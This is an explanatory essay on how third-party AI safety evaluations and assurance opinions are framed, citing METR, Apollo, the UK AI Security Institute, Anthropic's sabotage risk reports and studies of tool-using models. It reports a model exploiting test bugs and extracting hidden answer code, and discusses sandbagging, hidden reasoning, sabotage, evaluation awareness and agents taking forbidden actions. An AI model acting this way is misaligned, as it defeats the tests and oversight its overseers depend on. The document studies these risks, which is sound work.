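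All of this assumes that the trend will not break, whether from an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR wrote that it could not rule out such a break, and that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. Accountants would call this a projection rather than a forecast. The evaluators can vouch for the arithmetic much more firmly than for the assumption that the trend will continue.

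The judgement also depended on facts about the model that only OpenAI knew. METR sent the company a checklist and published a summary of the answers next to the assumptions those answers were meant to support.

| Assumption | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| No training gave the model a reason to hide relevant information or otherwise made the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in the text the model writes while it works |
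| The model is not much better than existing ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fit the trend for the computing power that went into training. There is no particular reason to expect the reasoning text to be harder to monitor than the evaluators would assume |
| The results agree with what OpenAI's own researchers have seen | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
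| The model has no unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and gives it no security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. Several are narrower than the assumptions they support. OpenAI ruled out *direct* pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, but training can also teach a model to hide things indirectly. OpenAI also said it knew of no contradicting evidence, which is reassuring only to the extent that its staff had looked for some. An outside reader cannot assess the last row because the information is secret.

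Even the identity of the model was uncertain for part of the two weeks. On 11 November OpenAI told the evaluators which version was final. A day later it warned them that a bug might have affected that version and that they should ideally rerun the tests. Unless the report clearly refers to an early version, its results come from after that warning. In this case, an auditor could easily have got wrong a condition like the first one in the opinion on M, that the weights are those tested.

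### Did the projection hold?

In June 2026, METR reported on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a revised task set called Time Horizon 1.1. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard set-up. In some tasks it exploited bugs in the test environment to learn about the hidden tests that would score its work, and in one it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

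| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

If the standard figure were reliable, the projection would have held comfortably, because a model tested about two months after the projection's end date would still fall short of the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. But the interval extends to 40 hours, and METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the higher figures would not refute the projection, since OpenAI's models could have passed the limit between April and June.

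The change of tasks also complicates the comparison, because the evaluators had calculated the 13 hours 25 minutes from scores on the older set, and the same model can get a different time horizon on different tasks. Even the older set might not have shown whether the projection held, because the projected worst case was close to the longest horizon it could measure. METR had estimated that limit by combining the best result that any model achieved on each task. This hypothetical model had a time horizon of only about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half hours without some tasks that seemed faulty. These figures therefore leave it open whether the projection held. An evaluator who makes a dated prediction should ideally also specify in advance the test that will decide it, and make sure that the test can still produce a result when the date comes.

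### When evaluators withhold a judgement

METR would not endorse a number for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's own measurement would have been stronger evidence. A particular model can depart from a trend, so the conclusion depends mostly on OpenAI's scores.

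Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the developer Anthropic. Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. It had received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no instances of egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was published with the model. It includes a summary, co-written and endorsed by Apollo, with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

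This is a disclaimer in the accountants' sense, because the evidence was missing and the gap affected everything Apollo had set out to judge. The warning is important because "no instances of egregious misalignment" would look like a favourable result if quoted alone.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced a similar difficulty with the same model but stated its judgement differently. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute tested an early version for three working days, reported no sabotage of AI safety research in its tasks, and listed reasons the finding might be wrong. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, or behave differently because it recognised the tests. The institute had also tried only a limited number of scenarios, all about safety research.

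Both responses seem defensible. The institute reported what happened in its own tests, which was true whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested, while Apollo would have had to judge the model's alignment more generally. Evaluators can often avoid a disclaimer by narrowing the claim. But customers want to know how the model will behave in use, and a finding about a few simulated scenarios may be too narrow to help them.

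### Extending an opinion to models that resemble the old one

METR's judgement covered OpenAI's future models up to a set date. Anthropic has tried to extend its judgements to its own future models based on how closely they resemble one it has already assessed.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present this first attempt as practice for duties the company expects to have under its safety policy. They define sabotage as actions, such as corrupting safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk without claiming that it meets a level fixed in advance. They put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at very low but not completely negligible.

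In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) gives no probability, explaining that the company does not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on one. It rests the conclusion on four supports:

- the model's limited capabilities
- its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals
- its similarity to earlier models that Anthropic knows better
- the company's monitoring and security.

Substantially weakening any one of them could substantially raise the risk. A closing section lists the conditions under which the conclusion would also apply to later models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, which at least shows that the conditions can exclude some models.

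As outside reviewer, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall conclusion and with its extension to other models within the scope. Near the start of the review, the evaluators had sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that they expected to be load-bearing. They asked the company to say whether it could confirm each one, and to explain briefly. The assumptions included these:

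- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform in tests on purpose at any stage of training, although monitoring should have caught it.
- The developer knew of no reason why the model's reasoning text would look misleadingly innocent.
- The reviewers' access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

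METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so a reader can see what the review depended on without knowing whether Anthropic confirmed it. The OpenAI table is more informative in this respect. The checklist did lead Anthropic to revise parts of its report. The company first indicated that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text, but when the reviewers asked for details, it investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A vaguer request for information might not have revealed this.

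The reviewers graded each disagreement by its effect on the main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change it. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a supporting claim but left the conclusion standing, and a critical issue would probably have overturned it. After revisions to both documents, nine minor and three significant issues remained:

- The model might hide bad intentions without ever writing them down in its reasoning, so the lack of suspicious text was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.
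- Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, might have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which probably depends on its own precautions.

These grades serve a purpose similar to that of "material" and "pervasive" in accounting. A board member given only a list of twelve complaints could not tell whether they put the opinion in doubt.

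### Writing down what would undo the opinion

METR also wanted the pilot report to state more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, comes closer to doing this. Its last section lists 13 claims that its conclusion depends on and that could plausibly stop being true, each with an example of a circumstance that would cast doubt on it. Four of them read roughly as follows.

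| Load-bearing claim | Circumstance that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Every widely deployed model has had an alignment audit | Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use |
| New models cannot defeat the safeguards around them | A new model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed |
| Many forms of monitoring reveal how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what a new model does in a setting where sabotage is possible |
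| Progress is gradual | Anthropic fine-tunes a new model with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning as its predecessor |

Employees can check a number such as 60% or 25 without reworking the whole argument. Anthropic also suggests a remedy for some failures; for instance, a newly fine-tuned model might stay within the scope after a partial repeat of the audit if the findings were no more worrying than before. An update needs no new audit if it uses less than 5% of the model's fine-tuning computing power and Anthropic has good reason to expect no relevant change in behaviour.

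METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) "mostly" agreed that the conclusion would extend to other models within this scope. The reviewers thought one claim was missing: that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. They cited the 2025 report as a precedent for the claim. One of the eight routes to harm in the report involves other developers, and the argument against that route would be much weaker if such a developer existed. Under the railway engineers' rule, which makes each team account for every condition it inherits, someone comparing the lists would have had to explain why the claim was missing.

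Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report changed during the review, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the version from 3 March. METR recommends the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues that appeared in the first. The reviewers expected the public version to resemble the March text, and promised an updated review if it contained changes that materially affected their opinions. Without this practice, a developer could attach a favourable review to a document that the reviewers had never seen.

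METR followed the same procedure for a section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report from February 2026. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

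None of the accountants' four forms of opinion clearly covers a case where the conclusion is right but the argument for it is flawed. A financial auditor who found good evidence elsewhere could approve the accounts. In AI, the flaw is worth reporting because the developer will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model, when that other evidence may be missing.

Some of that outside evidence only became available after the release. In the sabotage review too, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator who gives an opinion before release does not have this evidence. Judging by these two reviews, the same evaluators with the same documents might have given a noticeably weaker opinion the day before launch.

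### Can an evaluator add so many conditions that nothing is left?

An evaluator can make almost any opinion true by adding conditions. For example, the opinion "M takes no unauthorised actions, provided that it always follows its instructions" could never turn out false, but a customer would learn nothing from it.

In practice, conditions can become nearly circular. Before its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had judged that further "incremental" development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous. It defined incremental as a gain in capability no greater than that from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes in the model's design or in what it could access. This was close to judging that future models would be safe if they were not much more capable. METR later acknowledged the risk of circularity and decided to define future development by inputs, such as calendar time or growth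 in computing power. The six-month limit is such an input, but the condition that there be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough is not, and people may recognise a breakthrough only from the jump in capability it produces.

Even if none of an opinion's conditions are circular, each added condition makes the opinion less likely to apply to the customer reading it. If each of the five conditions on M has a 90% chance of holding in a given company, and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An evaluator who fears blame has a strong incentive to add more conditions, because each one gives the evaluator a little more protection.

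A condition is usually considered legitimate if the person relying on the opinion can check the condition beforehand, without already knowing whether the claim is true. The specimen only partly passes this test.

| Condition on model M | Can the customer check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Same weights | Not directly, if M runs on the developer's computers. The customer sees a version name and has to trust that the developer changes it whenever the weights change |
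| 2. Filters on | Yes, if the customer controls the settings. Otherwise only the developer knows |
| 3. No fine-tuning | Yes, unless a supplier in between has fine-tuned the model |
| 4. Similar users | Only roughly. "Resemble" has no agreed measure |
| 5. About 1% of tasks allow changes to records | Yes, by counting tasks in a trial period |

The evaluator could fix most of the weak entries. It could replace "resemble" with a list of features that a customer can compare, such as the users' language and occupation and whether members of the public can reach the system. It could say how far above 1% is too far. For the weights, it could ask the developer to promise notice of every change, and it could label the condition as dependent on that promise.

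People outside Anthropic cannot check much of its list of conditions. A customer cannot find out how many employees can see how a new model behaves, or how many rounds of reinforcement learning it had. This matters less than it seems to, because the main risk in that report arises inside Anthropic, and the people who must decide whether the conclusion still applies work there. For everyone else, these conditions are useful only if Anthropic reports when one no longer holds.

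Checkable conditions can also be so strict that no real deployment meets them. The opinion on M would then be precise and honest, but customers would learn from it only that it did not apply to them. Deleting the conditions would not help, because M's rate of unauthorised actions would still depend on how often it can change records, and customers would not know this. To shorten the list without misleading anyone, the evaluator has to test more kinds of users and more mixes of tasks, so that it has evidence for what it now assumes.

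## Which safety claims carry over to a new deployment?

The number of conditions an opinion needs depends on the safety claim it contains. An evaluator can conclude that a model cannot plan and carry out a cyberattack while assuming fairly little about the customer, but has to assume a great deal to conclude that the model will do no harm in a bank. Most safety claims about AI models fall into four kinds.

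| Claim | Example | Facts about a deployment that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do a dangerous thing | It cannot break into a well-defended network | Tools, further training or expert help that the evaluator did not try |
| Tendency: the model could do it but normally doesn't | It rarely deletes records without permission | Different instructions, tools, languages, users or lengths of task |
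| Safeguard: something around the model stops misuse | Filters block requests for help with weapons | Filters that are off or altered, more determined attackers, alerts that nobody reads |
| Harm: using the model causes no serious harm | No patient gets the wrong treatment because of it | Any of the above, and also what is at stake, who is affected and whether anyone checks the output |

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue for the first three, under the names inability, trustworthiness and control. A developer hopes to establish a claim about harm by combining such arguments.

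The opinion on model M is a tendency claim. M can delete a customer's file, and the evaluator estimates only how often it does so without permission. The opinion also relies on a safeguard, because its second condition requires the developer's filters to be on.

### Why an inability claim travels furthest

To test whether a model is unable to do a dangerous task, an evaluator gives it strong tools and plenty of computing time, removes its filters, and trains it on the task itself. A model that still fails should also fail in a customer's product, where it has fewer tools and the filters are on. The result carries over to milder deployments for the same reason that a reactor design assessed for severe site conditions is also suitable for milder sites.

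Clymer and colleagues break the argument into steps.

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model.
2. The team designs proxy tasks. These are stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the proxy tasks, for example on demonstrations by humans, and the model still fails.
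4. The developer argues that fine-tuning reliably brings out this kind of ability, and that the model will not acquire the ability later, while it is in use.

The weak point is that customers and criminals will build software around the model that the red team never thought of. Clymer and colleagues concede that no team is likely to find the best such software for a given task. The developer therefore has to argue that its team's software comes close enough to the best, or promise to test the model again when better software appears.

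An evaluator who tests only the bare model has much weaker grounds for claiming that it cannot do something. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson put OpenAI models inside software built for scientific research. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 62% of 50 graduate-level science questions by itself and 70% inside an agent called Biomni. The difference of four questions could be luck, but the builders of such agents are trying to produce gains like this. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore carries over to deployments weaker than the strongest set-up the evaluator tried, but is little evidence about stronger ones.

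Developers can also make fewer inability claims as models improve, because the models can do more dangerous tasks. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, and later on trustworthiness. If they are right, developers will first lose the claims that carry over most easily to new deployments, and for the most capable models they will have to rely on claims that depend on more conditions.

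### Why the other claims need more conditions

Evaluators can't test a model's tendencies under the most severe conditions, because nobody can rank tasks and languages from mild to severe. Clymer and colleagues name two reasons a model might not keep behaving as it did in tests. One is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of the tests and those of use. The other is a "black swan", a rare input that makes the model misbehave badly. If one task in 100,000 contains such an input, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it, while a customer who runs a million tasks a month should expect ten a month.

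How well a safeguard works depends heavily on who is trying to get past it. Clymer and colleagues point out that users may collectively put more effort into finding weaknesses than the evaluators did. A filter that is adequate for a tool that 50 accountants use at work can therefore be inadequate for a free public service. A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on who operates it, because a monitoring system's alerts don't protect anyone if the customer has no staff to read them.

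Whether the model causes harm depends on all of this and on how the organisation uses it, for example whether a recruiter checks the CV-sorting tool's rejections.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same divide as one between two professions. Safety engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. People who work on frontier AI usually ask "upstream" questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. An evaluator can answer upstream questions without knowing the deployment, but a claim about harm is downstream and depends on the context of use.

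### Is safety a property of a model at all?

Some researchers think it is mostly a mistake to judge an AI model's safety before its deployment context is known. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningful only once a context is specified.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, just as an ordinary office email might. The harm lies in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They see the same pattern elsewhere. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and someone spreading disinformation could request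 accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming email. They argue that the same output can serve a harmful or a harmless purpose, and that the model often lacks the information to tell which. So however well a developer trains the model to refuse, it will help some criminals, turn away some honest users, or both.

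The claim is mainly about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and to hidden instructions that hijack a model. They also exempt content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual abuse images of children. They originally exempted intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented, so their rule covers these images too.

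Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protective measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. His reply is about where to put defences. A more important reply for assurance opinions is that the phishing argument assumes the model can do the task, and concerns whether it can tell good purposes from bad. A model that cannot write working attack software doesn't need to make that distinction. In this respect, limits on what a model can do don't depend on how people use it.

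Claims about a model's abilities are only partly independent of its deployment. A customer can change those abilities by adding tools or training, and how much an ability matters depends on the user's other resources. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a bioterrorist's hardest steps were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result, so a model with a lot of textbook knowledge might add little. Their judgement was about the models of 2024 and needs checking again for each new generation.

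Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for claims about what a model cannot do. They want red teams to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models, such as automating an attack from researching the victim to hiding the traces. A finding that no current model can complete such an attack would be useful before any customer was known. Their argument is a strong objection to an opinion that a model "is safe" or that it refuses misuse, but a much weaker objection to an opinion that it cannot do some specific thing.

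### Safe components that form an unsafe whole

An evaluator's judgement can be correct about the part examined and still mislead the customer about the whole system. Brundage and colleagues list four forms of this abstraction error, two of which are especially relevant to deployers. One is that a system built from safe components can be unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still enable harm once software lets it chain many tool calls. The opposite error is also possible, since strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies.

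*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 11 models that can process both images and text failed to refuse harmful requests, with and without tools. The requests came from three public collections, and each combined a picture with a question, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and "How can I do this?" Without tools, the model answered immediately. With tools, it could first label the objects in the picture, zoom in, read any writing or run a short program on the image, any number of times.

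| Model | Failed to refuse without tools | Failed to refuse with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 32.3% | 38.0% |

Every model did worse with tools on every collection. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, or about a sixth of the original rate.

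The instructions for the two set-ups had to differ because one had to mention tools. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on five models with much shorter instructions, and the increase was 3.8 points instead of 4.2. They also tried a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture. Models failed about as often with the fake tool (34.2%) as with a real one (34.0%), so the tool's output seems to have mattered little. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers and agreed with human judges on 97 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

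Takehi and colleagues suspect that accumulating tool results obscure the harmful request. When they repeated the request and the picture just before the final answer, the failure rate fell by 7.6% on average. Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this is weaker evidence because a model already likely to comply would probably make more calls.

The harm in these tests was limited to text, but Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied actions in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five models tools for tasks in finance, healthcare, education and law, such as placing a trade or retrieving a patient's record, and defined 20 forbidden actions, such as going ahead without a required approval. They then gave each model 384 harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with the tools available.

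The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Once they had tools, they took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B each refused about three-quarters of the requests in chat, but with tools, Qwen took a forbidden action on 52% of those it had refused and Llama on 23%. A customer comparing only their chat scores would have seen no difference. The lowest rate, 10%, is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the model that achieved it, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule.

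This comparison is less clean than the one with pictures. The tool-use version of each request named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the set-up. The researchers also scored the tool calls that the models wrote but did not run them.

One cause may be the technical format of tool descriptions, which hardly any customer would think of as a safety setting. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent set-up one by one and measured how well an internal signal linked to refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored this as the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The score was 0.93 in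 chat and fell to 0.74 when the input included technical descriptions of the tools. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised it to 0.89, while making the chat input longer had little effect. When the researchers had models judge each request using the plain descriptions before acting on it, the average refusal rate across four models rose from 24% to 71%.

The effect also depends on the combination of model and software. Lee, Sriram and Erichson sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both on their own and inside five scientific agents, without trying to trick them. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful answer. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests. It did so for 36 inside an agent called DrugAgent, but for only one inside another agent, STELLA. None of the five agents raised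 the rate for the newer GPT-6-Luna. An AI model judged the answers, so some that counted as harmful may have been chemically useless, but this is unlikely to explain the increase from one to 36.

Chat tests still have some value. For the leading models in the picture study, the rate was only a few points higher with tools than without. But the increase was several times larger for other combinations of model and agent software, and an evaluator could not have identified those combinations from the model's chat score or the software's name. An evaluator who has tested refusals only in chat should make the opinion conditional on the model being deployed without tools.

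### Configuration drift

The other abstraction error that matters to deployers is configuration drift, in which changes to prompts, filters, tools or routing make the system in use differ from the one evaluated, even if the model's weights stay the same. A developer may swap one safety filter for another, or send some customers' requests to a different model at busy times. A customer may connect a search engine or switch on a memory feature. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can substantially alter the risk even when they look modest.

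Part of the experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how much one such change can matter. They gave each model three versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions from the company running the product. One described the model's role neutrally, one added safety reminders, and one encouraged the model to use its tools. Of the requests that the models refused in chat, the table gives the share that led to a forbidden action when the models had tools.

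| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

An evaluator who tested Gemma with the safety reminders would have reported 3%, but a customer who replaced the reminders with a neutral description of the job would have got 25% from the same weights and tools.

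The five conditions in the opinion on model M cover the weights, the filters, fine-tuning, the users and the share of tasks that allow changes, but not the system prompt. A customer could rewrite the prompt, truthfully report that every condition holds, and run a system that the evaluator never tested. The evaluator could fix this by adding a condition on the system prompt, or by testing M with several quite different prompts and reporting the worst result.

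Drift affects the four kinds of claim to different degrees. An inability claim that an evaluator tested without any filters still holds if someone removes a filter, though a powerful new tool could make it false. A safeguard claim may fail as soon as someone changes a filter's threshold. A tendency claim may fail after almost any change, and often nobody can tell whether it has failed without testing.

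### When the people are different

A safety judgement can fail even when the product is unchanged, because the people it is used on differ from those in the developer's data. For example, Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

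Epic's sepsis prediction model has a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Epic's own fact sheet gives 76% to 83%. Random scoring would give 50%.

Part of the difference came from what each evaluation measured. The researchers excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened, when a warning is of little use. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Epic's figure may therefore have been accurate for its own definition, but a doctor reading the fact sheet would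 naturally have taken "sepsis" in its clinical sense.

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 47% to 83% across outside checks, so the model did worse than chance in one check and matched Epic's best figure in another. Differences between patients seem to explain some of this. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer, or several illnesses at once. A *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that scores across Epic's prediction models were generally lower and more variable in outside studies than in the company's own reports.

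Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. It did better, scoring between 82% and 92% in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. Epic had also changed the definition and the statistical method, so the improvement cannot be credited to local data alone. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and most alarms were probably of little use to staff. The researchers advised each hospital to validate the model locally.

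A model can rank patients well and still raise many false alarms, and the share of its alarms that are false depends on how common the condition is at each hospital. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients (these rates are invented). In a hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 56 correct alarms and 93 false ones, so 38% of its alarms are correct. Where only 20 in 1,000 develop sepsis, it raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. The model's error rates are the same in both hospitals, but nurses in the second have more reason to ignore its alarms.

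The opinion on M could go wrong in both of these ways. A customer's staff may differ from the office workers in the tests, which the fourth condition at least mentions. The customer may also have stricter rules than the evaluator about what counts as "unauthorised". M could then be below the evaluator's limit of 1 in 1,000 under the evaluator's rules but above it under the customer's.

### When the model recognises the test

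Drift and population changes arise after the evaluation is finished, but evaluation awareness, which concerned the evaluators of Claude Opus 4.6, makes the test evidence less reliable. If a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, the results can be wrong even for a deployment that matches the test in every listed respect.

Evaluators have to measure whether a model recognises a test separately from whether it acts on that recognition. To measure recognition, they can count how often the model's reasoning text mentions that the situation might be a test, but this misses cases where the model recognises the test without writing so. They can also ask the model to sort a mixture of records from tests and real use. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, which may overstate how often it considers the question unprompted.

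To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, evaluators have to vary how likely the model is to recognise it. They can run the same task in crude and realistic versions and compare the results. With access to the model's internals, they can also try to weaken the signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model misbehaves more. Neither comparison perfectly isolates the effect of recognition, because a more realistic task may also be harder, and weakening an internal signal can disturb other behaviour.

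Both measurements are needed to interpret a test result. Suppose the model recognises a share *a* of the tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at rate *r* in the others. The evaluator will measure a rate of (1 − *a*) × *r*, but the rate in use will be *r* if the model never mistakes real work for a test. If the evaluator measures 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks and the model recognised 80% of the tests, the rate in use would be 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 per 1,000. This is five times the measured rate and well over the limit in the opinion on M. But if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, the measured rate needs no correction, even if *a* is 100%. A high recognition rate therefore makes a good result uncertain but does not show that it is wrong.

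The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Evaluation awareness, tools and unfamiliar users all contribute to this gap. Evaluators can make tests harder for a system to recognise by closely simulating its deployment, but they would need to know roughly what that deployment will look like.

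Claims about a model's tendencies suffer most from evaluation awareness, because a model that recognizes a test can choose to behave differently. A separate filter that checks text against fixed rules will block the same text in a test as in real use. A claim that a model is unable to do a task is at risk only if the model fails on purpose. Fine-tuning gives some protection against this, since a model that still fails after training on worked examples of the task is less likely to be hiding the ability. Clymer and colleagues caution that such a failure is strong evidence only about the strategies in the examples. The model might still be able to do the task by a method that no human demonstrator used.

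## How much can tests say about use that has not yet happened?

According to the opinion on model M, the model's rate of unauthorised consequential actions is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Suppose the evaluator ran 3,000 simulated office tasks and M took no such action in any of them. M could change records in 30 of the tasks, which gives the 1% in the fifth condition. These numbers are invented, but the calculations would be the same with real ones.

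### From 3,000 clean tasks to a limit of 1 in 1,000

A test record with no failures rules out high failure rates, because a model with a high rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. It does not show that the model never fails. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure.

Call the failure rate *r*. If the tasks are independent, M gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − *r*, and through *n* tasks with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the evaluator rules out every rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit is:

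*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tasks it is 0.0998%, just under 1 in 1,000.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. About 4,600 tests without a failure would be enough for 99% confidence in that figure.

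If M had failed once in the 3,000 tasks, the limit would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The evaluator would then have needed more than 4,700 tasks in total, with no other failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. When nuclear engineers see a failure, they correct the software and restart the tests from the beginning.

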